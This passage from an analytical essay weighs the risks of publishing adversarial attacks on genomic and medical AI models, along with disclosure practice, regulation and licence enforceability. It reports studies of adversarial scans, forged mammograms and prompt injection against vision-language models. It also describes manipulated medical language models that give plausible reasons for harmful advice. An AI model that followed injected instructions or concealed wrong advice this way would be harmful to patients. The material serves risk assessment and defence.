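- a motive, such as money or a wish to conceal something;
- a target, which is a model in actual use whose answers affect an important decision;
- access to the input, so that the altered scan or sequence reaches that model;
- adversarial examples that work on the target.

A release can give an attacker only adversarial examples, either ready-made ones that happen to transfer to the target model or code that makes new ones for it.

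A hypothetical example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose that at a particular hospital, in a given year, there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody wants to fool a diagnostic model, a 1 in 2 chance that the hospital uses a model worth fooling, and a 1 in 5 chance that the person can alter its input. The chance that all three are true is 1 in 500. If a release raises the chance that the attack works from 10% to 40%, the chance of a successful attack rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,250, which is four times as high but still small. If the hospital has no such model, the release does not change the risk there.

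This calculation treats the conditions as independent, but they often aren't. A doctor who wants a larger payment from an insurer also prepares the images and records that the insurer's software reads. If everyone with a motive also had access, the same release would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. People who already handle the data are probably a greater concern than strangers who come across a dataset online.

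### GenoAdv's misuse scenarios

MAGICS Lab warns of three kinds of misuse on GenoAdv's page. The table gives a rough judgment of each one against the four conditions.

| Scenario | Motive | Target | Access to the input | Working examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading genomic screening or diagnosis | Plausible, such as hiding an inherited risk | None of the dataset's tasks is a diagnosis | Needs someone who can alter the laboratory's files | Untested |
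| Manipulating a clinical model to mislead healthcare decisions | Plausible, such as fraud | Same problem | Same problem | Untested |
| Interfering with biosecurity screening | Rare but very serious | Screening is a different task | Easy, because the customer writes the order | Unlikely |

The lack of a suitable target weakens all three scenarios. An error in identifying a promoter, a chemical mark or a binding site is not itself a misdiagnosis. It could affect a patient if a laboratory relied on the model's output to interpret that patient's variants, but the attacker would have to know how the laboratory uses the model and which output would change the result.

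It is unclear how many working systems use genomic foundation models. Luo and colleagues write that research and industry have adopted them widely, and that they contribute to diagnostics by predicting which genes cause disease. For the diagnostic use, they cite research papers rather than a product in a clinic. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks, and that biological foundation models continue to struggle with cases very different from their training data. A laboratory that needed a tool for one diagnostic job would therefore often have good reason to choose something else. These findings concern performance, though, and don't show which tools laboratories and DNA suppliers actually use.

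In the biosecurity scenario, an attacker can easily submit altered sequences to screening software, since customers choose what DNA to order. However, GenoAdv contains altered versions of ordinary DNA, such as human promoters and mouse binding sites. A supplier would have no reason to refuse the originals, so a customer would gain nothing by ordering the altered versions. The Paraphrase Project showed that screening software can miss dangerous sequences, but the researchers had used AI to redesign those sequences for that purpose.

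An attacker also has little reason to assume that the examples would work on a new target, such as a diagnostic model with a different design and different training data. GenoArmory's success rates come from attacks on models that its team had trained for these tasks, and even those rates vary widely. Projected gradient descent removed less than 5% of HyenaDNA's accuracy on three of five similar mouse datasets and more than 90% on the other two.

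The GenoArmory release clearly makes attacks more convenient. The two attacks from language research did far more damage than FIMBA, and the release spares a skilled programmer the work of adapting them to DNA, which was already possible without it. The stakes are higher for generative DNA models than for these classifiers, because generative models can produce new sequences instead of only labelling existing ones.

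### Who would gain from fooling a clinical model

The motives are much clearer in clinical medicine. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) looked for them mainly in American medical billing. Insurers process billions of claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. Doctors and hospitals want higher payments, while insurers want to pay less and increasingly use machine learning to check claims.

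Doctors and hospitals choose the billing codes for each visit, so they already control the input. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues say that "upcoding", or billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, is rampant. Some doctors also exaggerate how long a patient was under anaesthetic. Other practices are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to use the code for metabolic syndrome when billing for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the claim. It recommended billing for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen them so that the insurer will pay.

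Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that such habits could count as proto-adversarial attacks. He saw the danger in cases where the person who submits the data wants something different from the person who runs the model. He said "There's way more effective ways to kill a person", so he was not worried about a malicious doctor changing cancer diagnoses.

Medical fraud involves large but uncertain sums. The *Science* article calls it a $250 billion industry. *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* cites a conservative estimate of 3% of US health spending, or over $100 billion in 2019, and other estimates as high as 10%. These figures cover fraud of every kind. They are evidence that plenty of people are willing to cheat insurers, but they don't measure how much of the money depends on a model that an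 adversarial example could fool.

Finlayson and colleagues give a hypothetical example of when such an attack would become worthwhile. In it, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier judges the photograph to be malignant. A dishonest clinic would begin by sending in pictures of other people's melanomas. The insurer might respond by checking that each picture belongs to the right patient. Their 2018 paper had explained that this check could work because skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The clinic could then turn to adversarial noise, which changes the classifier's answer but leaves the patient recognizable.

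A set of altered photographs would be useless to this clinic because they would show other patients. The clinic would need code to alter its own patient's photograph and a way to make the result work on the insurer's private model. The restrictions on GenoAdv cover the examples but not the code, so here too they would leave the more useful part unrestricted.

A universal perturbation is an exception because a person could reuse a published one without being able to make it. It is a single pattern that misleads a model when added to almost any image. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) retells a scenario from Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 paper in which an eye doctor fixes such a pattern to the camera lens, so that the image-reading system marks every patient as having the disease. In another of the scenarios, an insurer that cannot change the eligibility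 rules for eye surgery adds noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

Drug companies could be similarly tempted. The 2018 paper cites a study that put the median revenue of a new cancer drug at $1.67 billion four years after approval. If a regulator accepted an algorithm's reading of scans as evidence that a drug works, a company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment. Others might manipulate a model to help a patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor requesting an opioid painkiller for a patient who badly needs it. If an insurer's risk model would reject the request, the doctor could word the record so that the model approves it.

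Hospitals can also make access harder. Finlayson and colleagues suggest computing a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each image at the moment of capture and storing it securely. If the image that reaches the model has a different hash, someone has changed it. This would catch noise added to the file afterwards, whether the attack was published, secret or not yet invented, but not a pattern on the lens or a camera held at a carefully chosen angle, because these make the image misleading before it is hashed.

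### Forged mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) measured how well altered mammograms fool both a model and doctors. The study used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had breast cancer confirmed by biopsy. The researchers trained one model to detect cancer, then trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from those that showed cancer.

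The model correctly identified 44 of the 74 test images with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. The researchers altered these 363 images, and the model's classification changed for 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 images, and inserting one worked in 209 of 319. The model was fairly weak even on unaltered images, missing 30 of the 74 cancers.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at an equal mix of real and altered mammograms and said whether each image was real, without having to make a diagnosis. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of images that showed what the generators had changed and repeated the test with new images.

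| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images recognized, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

The training helped two readers spot more forgeries, but one of them also began to reject about half of the real images. The five readers' overall accuracy averaged 64% both before and after the training, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was partly easier than ordinary work, because the readers knew to look for fakes, and partly harder, because they had no medical history or earlier scans to compare.

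Zhou and colleagues call the altered mammograms adversarial, but most of them would not meet the strict definition. If the generator has removed all visible signs of a tumour, a model that reports no cancer has read the image correctly. The error is in the image, as with Mirsky and colleagues' tampered CT scans. A convincing forgery should mislead any competent model, and possibly the radiologist too, so the forger doesn't need to know which model the hospital uses. The forger does need software that makes convincing forgeries and access to the hospital's image files. Publishing a trained generator would therefore help this kind of attacker more than publishing the diagnostic model.

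### From open models to commercial ones

For adversarial examples in the strict sense, the added risk depends largely on whether an attack developed on a public model also works on a private one. That can depend heavily on the private model's design. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe an experiment in which researchers made adversarial retinal images against one neural network and tested them on two other systems. Accuracy fell by 45% on another neural network, but by only 0.6% on a hybrid system that looked for specific lesions.

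Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, tested models that take both an image and a written question. They used 18 cases of confirmed cancer, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and skin photography. With full access to MedGemma, Google's open medical model, their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. They do not define success, but it presumably means that the model failed to report the cancer. They then made adversarial images on three other open models and tried them on MedGemma and three commercial systems. They also tested prompt injection, or hiding instructions to the model in the text or the image.

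| Model | Images made on other models | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 57% |
| MedGemma | 37% | 38% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 17% | 69% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 48% |

In the two MedGemma results, attacks succeeded about 37% of the time without access to the model's internals and more than twice as often with it. When a hospital runs an open model unchanged, every attacker has that access, whether or not anyone publishes an attack on the model.

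Transferred images fooled GPT-5 slightly more often than they fooled MedGemma, and the two Claude models less often, but the sample is far too small to rank the systems. If 44% means 8 of 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 66%, and for 1 of 18 cases it is about 1% to 26%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Prompt injection, a simpler attack, did better in every case, although on MedGemma the difference was negligible. It requires only the ability to write an instruction where the model will read it, without gradients, a substitute model or a dataset. For someone who can do that, a published set of adversarial images adds little. The images could still be useful where a person also checks the input, because a doctor might see a stray sentence on a scan but would not see adversarial noise.

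Attackers can also manipulate medical language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes manipulated models that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The researchers also found that the models could give plausible reasons for wrong advice, which makes the manipulation harder to notice. They suggest that drug companies and healthcare providers might have an interest in such attacks.

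### Real attacks, and the comparison with software

All of these results come from experiments. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that advanced adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". That year, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant real-world impact. Zhou and colleagues (2021) and Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) still describe a potential threat, and neither paper reports a case of someone using an adversarial example against a working clinical model.

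The lack of a documented case is only partly reassuring. The 2019 statements are more than seven years old, and hospitals and insurers now use far more AI. A successful attack would also be hard to recognize, because an error caused by an altered scan looks just like an ordinary mistake. Without something like a stored hash of the original, an investigator would have nothing to check the scan against. Still, upcoding is common and easy, and people who can cheat an insurer by picking a different code have little need for an adversarial attack.

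With so few known cases, one possible comparison is computer security, where researchers often publish exploit code, meaning programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Counting attacks before and after publication can't by itself show whether publishing the code makes attacks more common. Researchers tend to write exploits for the flaws that matter most, which criminals would be likely to attack anyway, and publication also prompts defenders to look for attacks they had been missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI-assisted cyberattacks, where a rise in reported attacks may partly reflect better detection.

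Even good evidence that published software exploits lead to more attacks would apply only partly to clinical AI models. Copies of the same version of a program share the same flaw, so one exploit can work on thousands of computers, and criminals can search the internet for unpatched machines. A hospital's diagnostic model may be unlike any other, and it usually runs on the hospital's internal systems, where outsiders cannot send it scans. The comparison with software is closest when many clinics run the same published model unchanged and accept images from outside, and weakest for a model that one hospital has trained on its own patients' data.

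Criminals also get more from a software exploit than from an adversarial scan. Control of a computer gives them data to steal or a network to hold to ransom, and they can often decide later how to use it. Fooling a classifier produces one wrong answer about one patient, which is worth money only to someone who already had a use for it. Any increase in attacks after a release of adversarial scans would therefore probably be smaller than one that follows the publication of an exploit.

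### Tools with no safeguards

Attack material can also help someone get past a safeguard, but most biological AI tools have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, put the share for 2025 at fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Both counts may come from the same data.

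Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a larger survey from February 2026, similarly found that 3.2% of 1,196 models (about 38) had documented safeguards. More than half of those were general-purpose language models from the leading AI companies. Among the other biological models, 1.4% had documented safeguards.

If a design tool has no safeguards, a published attack adds little, because an attacker can misuse the tool directly. Attackers can also easily undo some existing safeguards without an adversarial example. Epoch AI notes that if developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training but publish its parameters, other people can train the missing ability back in.

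The 3% figure is much less relevant to diagnostic classifiers. The surveys count measures against misuse, such as filtering harmful outputs, restricting access or removing dangerous sequences from the training data. None of these is designed to stop a model from misclassifying an altered scan. An attacker who wants a diagnostic model to give a wrong answer needs adversarial examples whether or not the developer has taken steps against misuse.

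Epoch AI's survey is more informative about how easily an attacker could get a copy of the target. Developers had published the parameters of about 23% of the models, so anyone can attack those in private with full access. About one model in five was adapted from an existing one, and 58 of these were based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Epoch AI did not test whether attacks on a base model also work on models adapted from it, but if they do, a release aimed at a popular base model could affect many more systems than one aimed at a single classifier. Epoch AI removed the details of safeguards from the public version of its database, and people with a legitimate interest have to ask for them.

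## Whether warning developers first leads to a fix

If an attack on a popular base model also works on models adapted from it, the base model's developers are the obvious people to warn. Supporters of advance notice hope the developers will fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. Software companies often manage this, and so did the DNA suppliers in the Paraphrase Project. Fixing a flaw is harder with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developers don't control the copies and may not know who has them.

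### How software companies handle a reported flaw

The main international standard for disclosing software flaws is ISO/IEC 29147. ISO (2018) addresses it to vendors that choose to practise disclosure, so it binds nobody by itself. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's work between receiving a report and publishing a remedy. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* adapts the companion standard into practical guidance. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors, and CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.) The usual steps are:

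1. Report: the researcher describes the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Acknowledgement: the vendor confirms that it has received the report and stays in touch with the researcher.
3. Verification: the vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. Remedy: the vendor develops and tests a solution, ideally a software patch.
5. Agreed date: the researcher and the vendor settle when to publish, and keep the details private until then.
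6. Public notice: the vendor publishes an advisory. The standard's clauses, as listed by the German standards body DIN, include entries for the affected products, the severity of the flaw and the remedy.

CERT/CC adds a last phase, deployment, in which the fix reaches the systems in use. Customers who never install the update remain exposed, even if the vendor does everything else well.

A set publication date gives the vendor a reason to fix the problem quickly. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, or on another date negotiated with the researcher. Because the 45 days run from that first attempt, a vendor can't delay publication by ignoring the report.

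There is good evidence that warning developers leads to fixes in ordinary software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure by outsiders improved security and made companies release patches much sooner. The record for machine learning is short and less encouraging. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes how another team told several companies that a single invisible character could mislead their commercial language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. This case is closer to adversarial DNA than an ordinary software bug is, because both attacks slightly alter a model's input.

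### How the GenoArmory letter compares

Luo and colleagues shared their findings with the teams behind DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA, GenomeOcean and the Nucleotide Transformer models. The table compares their published example letter, and what the paper reports about the outcome, with the usual disclosure steps.

| Step | What happened with GenoArmory |
|---|---|
| Report | The letter offers findings, adversarial examples and scripts, but names no product or clinic that uses the models |
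| Acknowledgement | The paper reports no reply |
| Verification | The scripts would let a developer repeat the attacks, but the paper reports no such check |
| Remedy | The letter mentions adversarial training as a promising defence, without asking for a particular fix |
| Agreed date | None |
| Public notice | The team published a paper, code and a dataset, but no advisory on what users of each model should do |

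The letter's argument is strongest on the report to developers. A developer who received the examples and scripts could run them and see the model's answers change. In software, such a demonstration would usually prove that there was a flaw, because a program that crashes or leaks a password has plainly failed. With DNA, developers would first have to establish that the original labels still held for the altered sequences before treating the changed answers as errors. The letter doesn't discuss this problem.

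The developers would also have found it hard to judge the urgency. A wrong answer about a promoter might matter far more in a hospital's analysis than in a student's project. In their letter, Luo and colleagues described weaknesses in the models but did not mention anyone who depends on them. They may not have known of any such user, which would be reasonable, but it left the developers with no particular patient or laboratory to protect.

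The paper doesn't date its letter to the developers, so readers cannot tell how much notice they had. This was the easiest fault to avoid. The GenoArmory software went public on 15 May 2025, so the team would have had to write by 31 March to allow the 45 days that CERT/CC normally gives. ISO considers coordination especially important when a flaw affects several vendors, as this one did. If one of the four teams had wanted time to retrain its model, the other three and the GenoArmory team would have had to delay disclosure too.

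The developers also had not made the exact models that failed, because Luo and colleagues attacked versions they had fine-tuned themselves. InstaDeep, for instance, could not repair a promoter classifier that someone else had built from its Nucleotide Transformer. It could have tried to make the base model more robust, but nobody had shown that this would make the fine-tuned classifiers more robust too.

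The letter is evidence that the researchers notified the four teams, but not that the notice led to a fix. The teams may have replied privately or changed something later.

### Why open models are hard to repair

A developer who wants to fix an adversarial weakness may not have a patch to offer. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) explains that people usually think of patching a model as retraining it until the flaw is gone. But retraining can cost too much and rarely comes with a guarantee against new flaws. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of a patch for some kinds of flaw, but a model could meet the definition and still have the flaw.

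CERT/CC reached a similar view in March 2020, when it published a vulnerability note on adversarial examples covering any neural network trained with the usual gradient method. It described the problem as "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out, together with ordinary layers of security around the model. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note did not concern any particular product. In a sense, the note gave public notice to the makers of every neural network, but the models were still vulnerable when GenoArmory appeared five years later.

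A developer might also have good reason not to apply the known remedy, adversarial training. It often lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, whereas a software patch seldom makes a program much worse. A team whose users are mostly biologists working with unaltered data could reasonably decide to leave the model as it is.

Developers who release a hardened version can't recall the old copies or make anyone switch. Users who have already adapted the old model have to adapt and test the new one for every task. A laboratory that used DNABERT-2 for all 26 of GenoArmory's datasets would need 26 new classifiers. A careful laboratory might put off switching for months, particularly if it had validated the old version and published results with it.

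Private warnings are also difficult, because developers have no list of users if people can download the model without logging in. Suppose 200 laboratories have adapted such a model and its developers happen to know 40 of them. If half of those 40 retrain after a private warning, 20 laboratories are safer by the agreed date. The 160 that got no warning learn of the risk only from the public notice, at the same time as any attacker. These numbers are invented, but any developer who doesn't know the users has the same problem.

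Open-source software has many of these problems and still benefits from coordinated disclosure. People run old copies of programs for years, and maintainers rarely know who those users are. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* warns that a project with two maintainers may lack the equipment to validate a report, while a project with commercial support may have a trained security team. A genomic model from a university laboratory is probably more like the two-person project.

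Unlike software, genomic models mostly lack a reliable way to identify which copies a flaw affects. Programs have version numbers, public databases list the known flaws in each version, and a company's tools can compare those lists with what it has installed. A fine-tuned genomic model might be saved in a folder called "promoter_final", with no record of its base model. Better labelling would help identify affected models, but there would still be no real patch for them.

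Responsibility is also unclear. The base model's developers may have intended it only for research. Someone else may have adapted it and published the result as a demonstration, which a laboratory may then have used to analyze patients' DNA. Each could plausibly expect someone else to check for adversarial weaknesses. The laboratory is in the best position to check, because it knows what the model is for and who could alter its inputs, but it is the least likely to receive the warning.

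### What a warning can still achieve

Warning developers can be worthwhile even if they don't fix the model. Their simplest response is to add a warning to the model card, the documentation that usually accompanies a published model. The developers of DNABERT-2 could state that one published attack removed about 92% of the accuracy of classifiers built on it, and that nobody should use such a classifier for patients without further testing. This would take an afternoon, and it would reach people who download the model later as well as current users who check the card again.

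Some users can do the retraining themselves, as Krishnan and Rangarajan did without changing the base model. If their result extends to other attacks, a laboratory that has adapted a model doesn't have to wait for the original developers. But it needs to know about the attack and have the code, so publication is more useful to it than a confidential letter to the developers.

A laboratory that can't retrain could filter its inputs instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* points out that this may be an easier way to protect a system with several components. A laboratory could refuse any sequence file that has changed since it left the sequencing machine, for instance by comparing stored hashes. The laboratory controls this check, so it works whatever the base model's developers decide.

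Developers usually know some of their users, such as collaborators, paying customers and people who have written in with questions. Clinical users are probably more likely than most to have been in touch. Attacks on models nobody relies on, such as a promoter classifier from an abandoned student project, harm no one, so developers who warn even a few clinical laboratories may prevent much of the harm that was realistically possible.

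A better letter would give the exact model versions and tasks, propose a publication date, and ask each team to add a warning to its model card and tell any clinical users. The researchers could then report who replied and what changed. This would take very little effort, and if many researchers did it, others could see how often warning developers works.

### Manufacturers with a legal duty

When a company sells a medical device, by contrast, one organization is responsible for the finished product. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new applications for "cyber devices", which are roughly medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be open to cyberattack. The manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding vulnerabilities once the device is on sale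 and addressing them in a reasonable time, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. It must also provide a list of the device's software components and issue updates, as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

The list must cover open-source components, which could help match flaws to products. But the law refers to software and doesn't mention a model's trained parameters, so a manufacturer might list the program that runs a genomic model without listing the model itself.

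In June 2025, the FDA expanded its guidance on applications to explain section 524B. In that guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their disclosure process, their timetable for developing patches and how they will tell customers. Its 2016 guidance on devices already on the market recommends telling customers within 30 days about a vulnerability that poses an uncontrolled risk to patients, and distributing a fix within 60. A manufacturer that does both, and meets some other conditions, can avoid a formal report to the agency. These are recommendations, but they are far more definite than anything in the GenoArmory letter.

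In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists adversarial examples, which it calls "model evasion", among the threats a manufacturer should consider. Section 524B itself doesn't mention them, but the guidance would make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that it could ignore a reproducible attack on its diagnostic model. Fixing the model might still be slow. Retraining can change how well a device diagnoses, so a large change may need a new FDA review unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes.

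Many genetic tests fall outside these rules because American laboratories often design and run their own. The FDA tried to regulate these tests as medical devices, but a federal court struck down the regulation in March 2025 and the agency withdrew it that September. A laboratory that built a genomic foundation model into its own test would therefore generally not have to submit a disclosure plan to the FDA. Such tests are probably the most likely way for an open genomic model to reach patients, and they also carry the weakest duty to respond to a warning.

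In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A single round of adversarial training before launch might therefore not be enough. But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy under attack and has no rules on how providers should deal with outside researchers.

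The duty has not yet taken effect. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment under EU law. The second group includes most diagnostic software, whose manufacturers originally had until August 2027 to comply.

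Few genomic foundation models would come under Article 15 on their own. The Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't require people who publish free, open-source components to help the manufacturer that uses them. A company that turned such a model into a diagnostic product would be responsible for the product's robustness. Longpre and colleagues cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act because it requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure, but that act exempts products that fall under the medical device regulations.

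### Where a researcher could send a report

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI system have long complained that they don't know whom to tell. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc and argued that flaws in models need their own process, one that extends beyond security. The fullest early plan was *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and more than thirty others. It grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes for AI systems and better ways to share reports.

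One idea is to share reports through a coordination centre that sorts them by tags. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model. The same system could suit genomics well. InstaDeep and every laboratory that had adapted its Nucleotide Transformer could subscribe to a tag for that model, so reports would reach unknown users without anyone having to keep a list of downloads.

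Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 companies that sell substantial AI products. They found that 96 of them, or 36%, had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that had taken a position, 80% apparently accepted reports about adversarial examples, compared with 27% for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards). The sample came from lists that the research firm Gartner compiles for corporate buyers, so it would not include university laboratories, which publish many genomic models and may well be less prepared.

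Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in 2026. Four accept reports only about the operator's own products, and the other eight accept reports about any system. Their forms range from 7 fields to 53. There is little sign that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher in the GenoArmory team's position would have to contact each developer separately, as that team did.

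FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a researcher fill in one form, with as few as six required answers, and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a public demonstration version on 1 July 2026. At that stage, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organizations. One is CERT/CC, whose experts review each report and contact the affected developers if they think the report warrants it. They can also issue a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number for a known flaw.

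FLARE-AI is an improvement for genomic models, but it has some obvious gaps. The paper describes it as a service for general-purpose AI, and it isn't clear that a model trained only on DNA qualifies, although the paper lists "any" system as reportable. A more serious gap is that the paper leaves flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, since a weakness in DNABERT-2 would reach a clinic through fine-tuned models.

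In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary help from industry. The clearinghouse's task is to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, considers it potentially important but notes that the order gave little detail. A classifier that misreads an altered promoter has no bug in its code and may have no patch, so the clearinghouse would probably not be the right place to report the error.

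By late 2026, a researcher who found a flaw in a genomic model could report it to somebody. The model's developers are still the best first choice, and CERT/CC can coordinate if several models share the flaw. But CERT/CC can decline a valid report if the flaw is minor or staff are busy, and it might treat an attack on a promoter classifier as another instance of the weakness it described in 2020. Neither CERT/CC nor a university laboratory has a general duty to get the flaw fixed. If the researcher can show that the same attack works on a diagnostic product, the manufacturer is a much better recipient, because it controls the model that patients depend on and can tell its customers when to update.

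## What non-commercial and research-only terms can enforce

Warnings often don't lead to a fix, so researchers may hope that conditions of use will keep attack material away from people who would misuse it. MAGICS Lab relies on such conditions for GenoAdv, which it limits to non-commercial, non-clinical research. Their effect depends partly on whether they form a copyright licence, a contract or simply a request.

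### Licence, contract or request

A copyright licence lets people do things that the law otherwise reserves to the owner, such as copying or distributing a work. Anyone who copies the work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they have never seen the licence.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which users must click to accept before continuing. Terms that a website merely posts are much weaker, and the federal appeals court for the western states does not enforce them.

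| | Copyright licence | Contract accepted by clicking | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who copies the work | Only the person who accepted | Nobody |
| What counts as a breach | Copying or sharing beyond what the licence permits | Breaking a promise in the terms | Nothing |
| Who could sue | The copyright owner | The other party to the contract | Nobody |
| For what | A court order to stop, and damages | Usually damages for a proven loss, sometimes an order to stop | Nothing |

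In the United States, a copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim damages within a range set by law without proving a loss, while someone who sues over a broken contract normally has to show what the breach cost them. MAGICS Lab charges nothing for GenoAdv, so it would struggle to prove a financial loss from a breach.

The notice on GenoAdv's page mixes all three forms. The lab refers to a "research-only, non-commercial license", which is copyright language, but doesn't name a standard licence. It also lists promises that people make by downloading the data, and these probably form a contract because people must accept the conditions to get the files. The lab's description of harmful redistribution as a violation of "ethical AI research standards" is closer to a request, because no court enforces those standards.

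### Whether anyone owns an altered DNA sequence

The licence has legal force only if there is a copyright to license. In the United States, copyright protects what people express and excludes facts and discoveries. A natural promoter sequence is a fact about an organism. An adversarial version differs from it by a few letters, which a program chose.

Henderson and Lemley report that the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person. They apply this rule to chatbot text and the parameters of trained models, and it fits adversarial DNA at least as well. Luo and colleagues chose the attack methods but did not pick the substitutions one by one. The Office's manual for examiners also lists DNA sequences, including man-made ones, among the things the Office will not register. Some legal scholars have argued that engineered DNA deserves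 copyright because it resembles computer code, but that argument is weakest when no person wrote the sequence.

A collection of facts can qualify for copyright if someone selected or arranged them with a little creativity. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory does not meet this standard, and that copyright in a more creative collection does not cover the facts in it. MAGICS Lab might claim a narrow copyright in how it assembled GenoAdv, but it is very unlikely to have one in the sequences.

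European Union law adds a separate database right, which requires no creativity. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from taking a substantial part of it. But in 2004, in a dispute over lists of British horse races, the EU's highest court decided that investment in collecting and checking existing data counts, while investment in creating the data does not. Most of the work behind GenoAdv went into creating new sequences. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU, and MAGICS Lab is at Northwestern University in Illinois. A European laboratory that gathered adversarial examples from many published papers and verified their labels would have a much better claim.

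The owner of a database without these rights can still restrict its use by contract. In 2015, the same court held that EU database law does not limit such restrictions, though national law still might. The lack of these rights can therefore leave more room for contract terms in Europe, but it may leave less in the United States.

### Would an American court enforce the contract?

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that the terms companies impose when they sell or release generative AI are enforceable. Most of their reasoning also applies to datasets.

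Their main concern is pre-emption, the rule that federal law can displace state law, which includes contract law. If a company has no copyright in something but uses a contract to control who may copy it, the contract begins to function like a copyright that Congress chose not to grant. American appeals courts disagree about whether this is allowed.

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone database, although it assumed that the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract affects only those who accept it.
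- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by a lyrics website whose terms prohibited copying. The website did not own the lyrics, and the judges considered its contract claim equivalent to a copyright claim.

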